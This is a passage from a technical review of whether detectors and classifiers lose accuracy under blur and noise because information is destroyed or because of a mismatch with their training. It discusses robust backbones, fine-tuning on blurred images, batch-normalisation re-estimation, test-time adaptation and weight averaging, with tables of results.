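Replacing the front therefore accounts for about half of the 2.6-point gain. But it isn't clear that the CLIP layer causes this improvement, because He and colleagues trained the conversion module on images with Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and reduced contrast. The full method gained 6.7 points on those three corruptions and only 2.0 points on the other 19. He and colleagues also don't compare the method with a version that uses the detector's own first layer in place of CLIP's.

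The method helps much more with noise than with blur. Its average AP50 on the three noise corruptions was 31.1, compared with 21.7 for the best earlier method tested. On the four ImageNet-C blurs, its average was 17.5, almost the same as the earlier method's 17.6. We would expect this if early processing can average out noise but can't restore edges that blur has removed. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues tried six settings for how often the detector resets and reported the best one for each corruption.

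### Does a robust backbone stay robust?

If the backbone causes much of the loss, a backbone that handles corruption well should improve a detector even when the rest stays the same. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani tested this with Mask R-CNN on COCO, comparing four backbones first trained as ImageNet classifiers. Three were ResNet-50s that differed only in training. One was trained normally, one with added noise (ANT), and one on images altered in many ways (DeepAugment with AugMix). The fourth was an ordinary Swin-T of about the same size.

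In the first experiment, they froze the backbone and trained only the rest of the detector. In the second, they trained the whole detector, as is usual. The table shows the percentage of clean AP that each detector lost. For the detectors with frozen backbones, the averages over all 15 corruptions are calculated from the results for the four corruption groups.

| Backbone | Noise, frozen | Blur, frozen | All 15, frozen | All 15, fully trained |
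|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 36.1% | 44.0% | 29.3% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9% | 39.3% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 16.4% | 29.3% | 18.2% | 21.8% |
| Swin-T, ordinary | 18.0% | 38.2% | 21.3% | 18.1% |

The losses are much smaller than the roughly 50% that Michaelis and colleagues found for Mask R-CNN. Yamada and Otani don't mention averaging over severities, so they may have used milder corruption.

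The frozen experiment is the clearest evidence that the backbone's weights matter. With the same architecture and the same kind of head, a different set of backbone weights cut the loss from noise by more than half. ANT reduced the loss from noise by 14 percentage points, but the loss from blur by only 5. However, the experiment treats the backbone as a single unit, so the improvement could come from its first layers, its last ones or all of them.

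Training the whole detector removed some of the benefit. The DeepAugment version lost 11 percentage points less than the ordinary ResNet-50 with frozen backbones, but under 5 less after full training. Yamada and Otani had expected that training on clean COCO images might overwrite the robust features. Swin-T did best after full training, which they attribute to its architecture, since training cannot overwrite that. Its detector may also have had a higher clean AP, which would make the same loss in AP points a smaller percentage. But to explain the whole difference from the ordinary ResNet-50, its clean AP would have to be about 46% higher, which is unlikely for backbones of similar size.

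Michaelis and colleagues also tested robust backbones, using a Faster R-CNN without a feature pyramid. They pre-trained one backbone on ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on a mixture of those photographs and copies repainted in artistic styles. They then trained the detectors on ordinary images only. On PASCAL VOC, the mixture raised the average AP50 under corruption from 45.7 to 50.6, but on COCO it raised the average AP only from 15.5 to 16.0. COCO has far more training images, so the longer training may have overwritten more of what the backbone had learned in pre-training.

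Another of their backbones had a final round of training on ordinary ImageNet photographs after the mixture. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 48.9 on corrupted images, compared with 50.6 without this extra round, so some of the benefit was lost before detector training began. On COCO, the extra round raised the score on clean images and slightly raised the score on corrupted images, from 16.0 to 16.2.

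## Is the information gone, or was the network never trained to use it?

Yamada and Otani cut a detector's performance loss from noise by more than half by changing only its backbone's weights. The noisy images were the same, so they must still have contained information that the ordinary weights didn't use. But it isn't clear how much of the total loss comes from failing to use information that is still in the image.

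Blur and noise may reduce accuracy by destroying details the task requires, in which case no retraining or image processing can restore the lost accuracy. Alternatively, the corrupted image may still contain enough information, but a network trained on clean images has not learned to use it. Retraining the same architecture on corrupted images should then recover most of the loss. A network trained only on blurred images should also fail on sharp ones, even though sharp images contain more detail.

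### How much information is left

For noise, we can calculate the best possible accuracy in a simple case. Suppose an observer has to choose between two equally likely images A and B, knows exactly what both look like, and sees one of them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. No method can be right more often than

Φ(‖A − B‖ / (2σ))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below t. Take a distant pedestrian and a post, both 12 by 30 pixels, that differ by 10 grey levels at each of the 360 pixels. The length of the difference is 10 · √360, or about 190. At noise severity 1 (about 20 grey levels), the best possible accuracy is practically 100%. At severity 5 (97 grey levels, ignoring clipping), it is 84%, so even a perfect observer would make one mistake in six. If both objects were twice as tall and twice as wide, the limit at severity 5 would be 97.5%.

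A Gaussian blur weakens every frequency but removes none, so with unlimited precision we could undo it exactly by dividing each frequency by its blur factor. Noise and rounding prevent this. If the pedestrian and the post differ only in stripes that repeat every four pixels, a blur of s = 2 leaves 0.7% of the difference. Adding noise of severity 1 then lowers the best possible accuracy to 51%, barely better than guessing. If they differ in a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, 82% of the difference survives and the best possible accuracy stays near 100%.

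Blur or noise can therefore destroy some of the information in an image while leaving some that the network was never trained to use. How much each problem contributes to a failure depends on the size of the object, the strength of the corruption and the details that distinguish one class from another.

### Retraining a classifier on blurred photographs

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested the two explanations on VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. They resized ImageNet photographs to 384 pixels on the shorter side, blurred them, rounded the result to 8 bits and shrank it to 256 pixels for the network. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

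They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training from the existing weights for only three passes through the training photographs. The table gives the top-5 accuracy in percent for the original network and three fine-tuned ones. "Mixed defocus" means sharp images plus images with defocus blur of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels, and "camera shake" means sharp images plus images blurred along random curved paths.

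| Test images | Original | Mixed defocus | Radius-8 defocus only | Camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Heavy defocus lowered the original network's score by 29.9 points, and training on mixed defocus recovered 26.0 of them, or 87%. Missing information can account for at most the remaining 3.9 points. The result from the network trained only on radius-8 defocus lowers that limit to 2.5 points, and longer training might lower it further.

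The less obvious prediction also held for the same network, which labelled 88.4% of heavily blurred photographs correctly but only 16.1% of sharp ones. Sharp photographs contain at least as much information as blurred ones, so the lower accuracy must come from a mismatch with the training images.

When Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged the photographs to 512 pixels, the original network's accuracy on sharp images hardly changed (90.8%), but on images with radius-8 defocus it fell from 61.0% to 22.5%. Enlarging a blurred picture keeps all its information but makes every soft edge wider in pixels, and therefore less like the edges in the training images. Detectors often enlarge their input too, so some of their loss from blur could depend on this choice.

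The original network's predictions also became much less certain. The entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is higher when they are spread over more classes, rose from 1.18 on sharp images to 3.80 with radius-8 defocus. Assuming natural logarithms, that is like going from an even choice among about three classes to one among about 45. After fine-tuning, the entropy on the blurred images was only 1.66.

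### Repairing the image instead

Another way to remove the mismatch is to sharpen the image and leave the network unchanged. Vasiljevic and colleagues did this with a deblurring program that used the exact blur kernel and a statistical model of natural image patches. On a subset of the photographs, the original VGG-16 scored 61.6% on the blurred versions and 87.0% on the deblurred ones. The network fine-tuned on mixed defocus scored 87.2% on the blurred versions. Deblurring took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor, while the fine-tuned network needed no extra time.

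The two methods work differently but reach almost the same accuracy, which supports the conclusion that the blurred images still contained most of what the classifier needed. However, this was a best case for restoration, because the program was given the kernel and the only noise was rounding error. Undoing a blur that leaves 0.7% of a frequency multiplies the noise at that frequency by about 140, so even mild sensor noise would overwhelm the restored detail. A practical program therefore has to leave the most damaged frequencies weak or fill them in with guesses.

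A restored image can also look better without helping a network. Liao and colleagues' first denoiser, for example, reduced the pixel error of adversarial images but not the classifier's mistakes. Michaelis and colleagues also note that restoration programs are usually built for one type of distortion. Several types can affect a detector in a moving car within minutes.

### Where the fine-tuned network adapts

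If retraining repaired the first layers, sharp and blurred versions of an image should produce similar activations there. Vasiljevic and colleagues checked this at VGG-16's five pooling layers. At each position, they counted the channels that were above zero for one version of the image but not the other. If 64 of 512 channels differ, for example, the difference is 12.5%.

In the original network, the two versions differed at every depth. In the fine-tuned network, they still differed greatly in the early layers but became fairly similar at the fourth pooling layer and more so at the fifth. The network apparently didn't need to remove the early differences to label blurred images correctly, because it had learned to produce similar deep features despite them.

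This is a problem for any explanation in which disturbed edge features are enough to cause a wrong answer. But the evidence is slight, because the published comparison shows heat maps for only one photograph, without numerical values, and records only whether each channel is active, not how strongly.

Early layers might not adapt because their activations depend on too little of the image to identify blur. An activation in the first pooling layer depends on only 6 by 6 pixels. The radius-8 disc is about 11 pixels wide after the image is reduced to 256 pixels, so a blurred edge fills the whole patch and looks like soft shading. An activation in the fifth pooling layer depends on 212 by 212 pixels, which is enough to recognise that the whole picture is out of focus. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that blur may be easier to ignore once the features represent objects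 instead of edges.

### Finding boundaries is harder

Unlike an ImageNet classifier, a detector also has to locate objects. The same paper's closest test to detection uses semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The score is mean IoU, calculated from each class's pixels instead of from boxes, then averaged over classes. Vasiljevic and colleagues also calculated mean IoU using only pixels within four pixels of a boundary.

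| Defocus radius | Original, all pixels | Fine-tuned, all pixels | Original, near boundaries | Fine-tuned, near boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 70.0 | 68.2 | 55.5 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 33.5 | 44.2 |
| 6 | 35.2 | 51.3 | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 43.0 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

At a blur radius of 8, fine-tuning recovered 42% of the segmentation network's lost score, compared with 87% for the classifier. It recovered 41% near boundaries, so relearning to place boundaries was no harder than relearning the rest of the task. Vasiljevic and colleagues think segmentation is more sensitive to blur because blur smears neighbouring objects into each other.

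Part of the contrast with classification comes from the scoring. Top-5 accuracy can count an answer as correct even when the network confuses a poodle with a chow-chow, while mean IoU drops with every wrong pixel. The fine-tuning also used the much smaller PASCAL VOC training set, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily due to lost information.

The network's design may matter too. It classifies each pixel from activations at several depths of VGG-16, including shallow ones, much as a detector's feature pyramid combines shallow and deep maps. If its shallow activations stayed as different after fine-tuning as the classifier's did, the later layers had to compensate for the difference. A detector that uses shallow maps to place its boxes could have the same problem, so the classifier's 87% probably overstates what retraining can do for detection.

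### Activations on the wrong scale

Batch normalisation is one example of mismatch, because it keeps using the mean and standard deviation of activations on clean training images. If a channel's clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 and noise doubles their variance, the layer still divides by 1, so the normalised activations have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, instead of 1.

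That changes how many activations pass the ReLU. If the channel follows a bell curve and the layer then adds a learned shift of −1, 16% of positions come out positive on clean images and 24% with the noise. If blur instead reduces the spread to 0.45, only 1.3% do, so the channel's output is almost all zeros even though its edges are still there in weakened form.

One remedy is to recompute the mean and variance from corrupted images, which needs no labels. In the blur example, dividing by 0.45 instead of 1 brings the activations back to full strength. Noise is harder to correct because rescaling can't separate it from the signal. Dividing by 1.41 restores the total spread to 1, but the part that comes from the scene shrinks to 0.71, and the noise is still as strong as that part.

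Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found that about 32 corrupted images were enough to re-estimate the batch normalization statistics. Re-estimating them raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, from 39.2% to 48.7% on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images, so the gain recovers roughly a quarter of the accuracy lost to corruption. The method also raised the accuracy of classifiers already trained for robustness, from 58.1% to 63.3%.

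With few images, the new statistics are unreliable. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) therefore blends them with the old ones. For n test images,

μ = (N · μ_train + n · μ_test) / (N + n)

and the variance follows the same rule. N sets how much weight the training statistics get, as if they came from N extra images. With N = 16 and n = 32, the new statistics count for two thirds. The corruption error of 25 classifier architectures fell, often by about 10 points on the mCE scale.

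Batch size also matters. With *TTN* (2023), a later method of this kind, a convolutional classifier mislabelled 11.7% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images when it adapted on 200 at a time, 12.1% with 16, and 18.0% with one. The statistics also describe recent images, which may be corrupted differently from the current one. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary re-estimation works only if the corruption stays the same over many consecutive images. Its own method uses a small network to identify the corruption, then looks up statistics stored for that type.

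A normalisation layer applies a learned scale γ and shift β as well as its statistics. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, retrained only the scales and shifts of a ResNet-18 classifier, using images with one type of corruption at a time. The classifier had 20 ImageNet classes and an accuracy of about 87% on clean images. Retraining raised its accuracy from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise, which grows with pixel brightness.

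The retraining left every convolutional filter unchanged, including the first-layer edge filters. The filters must therefore have preserved most of the information the classifier needed, but the network had given it too little weight. Outdated normalisation statistics can't have been the cause, because the network used group normalisation, which computes new statistics for each image. The retraining used the same corruptions as the test, so the result helps diagnose the failure but isn't a fair measure of robustness.

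### Adapting a detector while it runs

Detectors have more to gain from adaptation because noise and blur reduce their accuracy especially sharply. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) reports that two unadapted versions of Faster R-CNN scored 10 to 14 on the three noise corruptions of COCO-C and 5 to 15 on the four blurs, compared with 36 to 43 on fog and brightness.

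Re-estimating the batch statistics may not help a detector as much as it helps a classifier. A detector usually processes only a few large images at once, so if two of them are mostly sky, the new mean is affected by the sky as much as by the corruption. Developers also commonly freeze a detector's batch statistics during training, and the later layers may depend on those exact values.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *STFAR*, point out that researchers developed nearly all methods of this kind for classifiers. They designed one for detectors, based on self-training, and report better results than with the classifier methods they adapted for comparison. It runs two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher detects objects in a lightly altered version of each test image, and its most confident boxes serve as labels for the student, which sees a strongly altered version.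 The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

teacher = β · teacher + (1 − β) · student

The student can learn the teacher's mistakes. Blur mainly causes the teacher to miss objects, and a missing box trains the student to treat the object as background. Chen and colleagues found that self-training alone can make the detector gradually worse as it processes more images.

The method compares the current features with the mean and covariance of features from clean training images, once for the backbone's whole feature map and once for the proposed regions. It penalises differences using a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For a single feature with a bell-curve distribution, shifting the mean by one standard deviation gives a penalty of 1, and doubling the variance gives 0.25. Updating the weights to reduce this penalty moves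 the corrupted features back towards the range that the rest of the detector was trained on.

Even perfectly restoring the mean and covariance of a detector's features doesn't guarantee correct features for any particular object. The detector could still miss a pedestrian whose edges have disappeared into the noise.

Adaptation can be quick when conditions are stable. *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update in Continually Changing Test* (2023) shows examples in which a detector trained on COCO meets one corruption after another and finds many more objects within about 100 updates of each change. These examples are selected pictures, not a measurement of AP. PISA, the 2026 method from the previous section, improved on earlier adaptation methods under noise but not under blur. However, the retrained classifiers show that blurred images retain more useful information than PISA used.

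### Texture, shape and repainted photographs

Some researchers trace the mismatch to the features networks use. According to Mummadi and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues used test images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They also trained a classifier on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which keeps most shapes but makes texture useless for telling classes apart. That classifier came to rely more on shape and also became more robust to corruption.

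Blur and noise both damage fine texture before they damage large shapes, so a detector that depends less on texture should cope better. Michaelis and colleagues tried the same training on Faster R-CNN, using repainted copies of the training photographs either in place of the originals or alongside them. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the average score over all corruptions (AP50 for PASCAL VOC, AP for the others).

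| Training images | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Repainted copies only | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training on both kinds of image recovered 24% of the corruption loss on PASCAL VOC, 21% on Cityscapes and 12% on COCO. The training images contained none of the 15 test corruptions, so these gains show that part of the loss in a real detector is due to mismatch. The same training raised AP in the densest simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes from 18.7 to 26.2. But on COCO, the corrupted score rose by 2.2 points while the clean score fell by 1.7.

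Reliance on shape may not have caused the improvement, because repainting also makes the training images far more varied. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two effects by training their ResNet-18 classifier on edge maps, which are line drawings that another network extracted from the photographs. Each network in the table except the first also had a second round of training that included ordinary photographs. The middle columns give the number of answers that matched the shape or the texture, out of 100 images in which the two conflicted.

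| Training images | Shape | Texture | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps used shape more than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it was less robust than the ordinary network. The most robust network used shape relatively little. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness, and that greater use of shape is mostly a side effect. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

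The edge-map network's first-layer filters looked more like clean, oriented edge detectors than those of the other networks. Even so, it scored 44.5% on Gaussian blur, hardly more than the ordinary network's 43.0%, though it did somewhat better on speckle noise, with 67.8% against 61.3%. Good edge filters in the first layer evidently don't protect a classifier from blur if the later layers were trained only on strong edges.

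### Training on one corruption may not help with another

Training a network on noise mostly doesn't help it with blur, as it should if the network simply lacked practice with imperfect images. In their 2017 paper *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam fine-tuned VGG-16 on Gaussian noise of up to 100 grey levels, on Gaussian blur of up to 10 pixels, or on both. In each case, half of the training images were clean. The scores below are areas under the curve of accuracy against distortion level, where 1 means perfect accuracy at every level. Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 are collections of object photographs.

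| Training | Caltech-101, noise | Caltech-101, blur | Caltech-256, noise | Caltech-256, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Both, one network | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Mixture of three networks | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

This may be because blur and noise need opposite adjustments, as they did for the bias of the Sobel filter. Faint activations should be kept under blur but not under noise. One network can learn both adjustments, since different channels can respond differently, but it was somewhat less accurate on blur than the blur specialist. The mixture in the last row avoids most of this conflict. It uses a small additional network to estimate from each image how much weight to give the clean, noise and blur specialists, but all three specialists have to run.

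Transfer between types of blur is better, though not always positive. In experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues, training on camera shake raised accuracy on radius-8 defocus from 61.0% to 82.4%, but training on defocus lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur from 83.3% to 80.7%. Defocus weakens edges at every angle, so the network may have learned to expect weak edges everywhere, while horizontal motion leaves horizontal edges sharp. Random camera shake includes movement in many directions, so training on it helps with both.

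Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch to recognise 16 kinds of object. Each network trained on a single distortion recognised objects under that distortion more accurately than people who saw the images for 200 milliseconds. A distorted image can therefore contain more useful information than human accuracy suggests.

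A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions at once but left out one of these two noises, the networks still scored only 11–14% on the omitted noise. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

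A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise might fail on uniform noise because it has learned to ignore extreme pixel values and rely on the rest. That rule can work for salt-and-pepper noise at a level of 20%, which leaves four pixels in five unchanged. Uniform noise alters every pixel but makes few of them extreme, so the rule no longer helps.

The failure isn't always so complete. When Yamada and Otani put a noise-trained backbone into a detector, it reduced the average loss over all three ImageNet-C noises. The 2018 experiment was a harder test, because its images with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast. Even so, a good score on the corruptions used in training isn't evidence of robustness to others.

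### What recent detectors gain from better training

Two recent papers try to make detectors more robust by changing only the weights. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the filters in the network's first stage. Early in training, it compares each filter's output on clean and corrupted copies of the same images. It keeps the half whose outputs change least and replaces the rest with altered copies of the filters it kept, made by flipping the weights or reordering the channels. Training then continues as usual.

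AP on corrupted COCO images rose for all four detectors, which are largely convolutional: from 17.5 to 18.2 for Faster R-CNN, from 17.1 to 17.6 for RetinaNet, from 25.5 to 27.0 for YOLOv8s and from 19.9 to 22.1 for YOLOv5s. The two YOLO detectors' scores on clean images fell by about one point, and Yang and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between clean and corrupted accuracy.

Faster R-CNN lost 20.1 points to corruption, and replacing its first filters with more stable ones recovered 0.7 of them. We would expect a larger recovery if unstable edge filters caused most of the damage. The test isn't decisive, because ordinary detector training after the replacement can change the filters again, and a filter whose output changes little under corruption may also carry little detail. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) got its best robustness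 to high-frequency corruption by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring activations in the first convolution, so the first layer can still be a useful place to intervene.

Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, recovered far more without showing the detector any corrupted images. They started with a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's colour photographs and fine-tuned it to find pedestrians in infrared surveillance images. Then they averaged the old and new weights:

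averaged weights = 0.5 · COCO weights + 0.5 · fine-tuned weights

The table gives AP50 at severity 5. In the "head only" version, the backbone kept its COCO weights and only the detection head was trained on infrared images.

| Infrared test images | COCO weights | Fine-tuned | Head only | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 86.7 |
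| Shot noise | 51.5 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 85.3 |
| Impulse noise | 56.6 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 88.5 |
| Defocus blur | 47.9 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 86.8 |
| Zoom blur | 2.5 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 22.8 |

The fine-tuned detector lost 26 points to Gaussian noise, but the averaged one lost only 9 with the same architecture and test images, so missing information can't explain most of the fine-tuned detector's loss. This is the most direct evidence of mismatch in a detector, although the task is easier than COCO because it has only one class and AP50 accepts roughly placed boxes. Under strongly reduced contrast, however, the averaged detector scored only 10.6, compared with 47.5 for the original COCO weights.

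Zoom blur is the only blur on which none of the versions comes close to its clean score. It averages copies of the image at increasing magnification, so an object far from the centre leaves a long streak, and its details may be lost. The streak also makes the correct box ambiguous, as with motion blur. Training a detector on zoom-blurred images with the original boxes would help separate these two possible explanations, because the detector could learn where the box belongs within the streak but could not recover erased detail.
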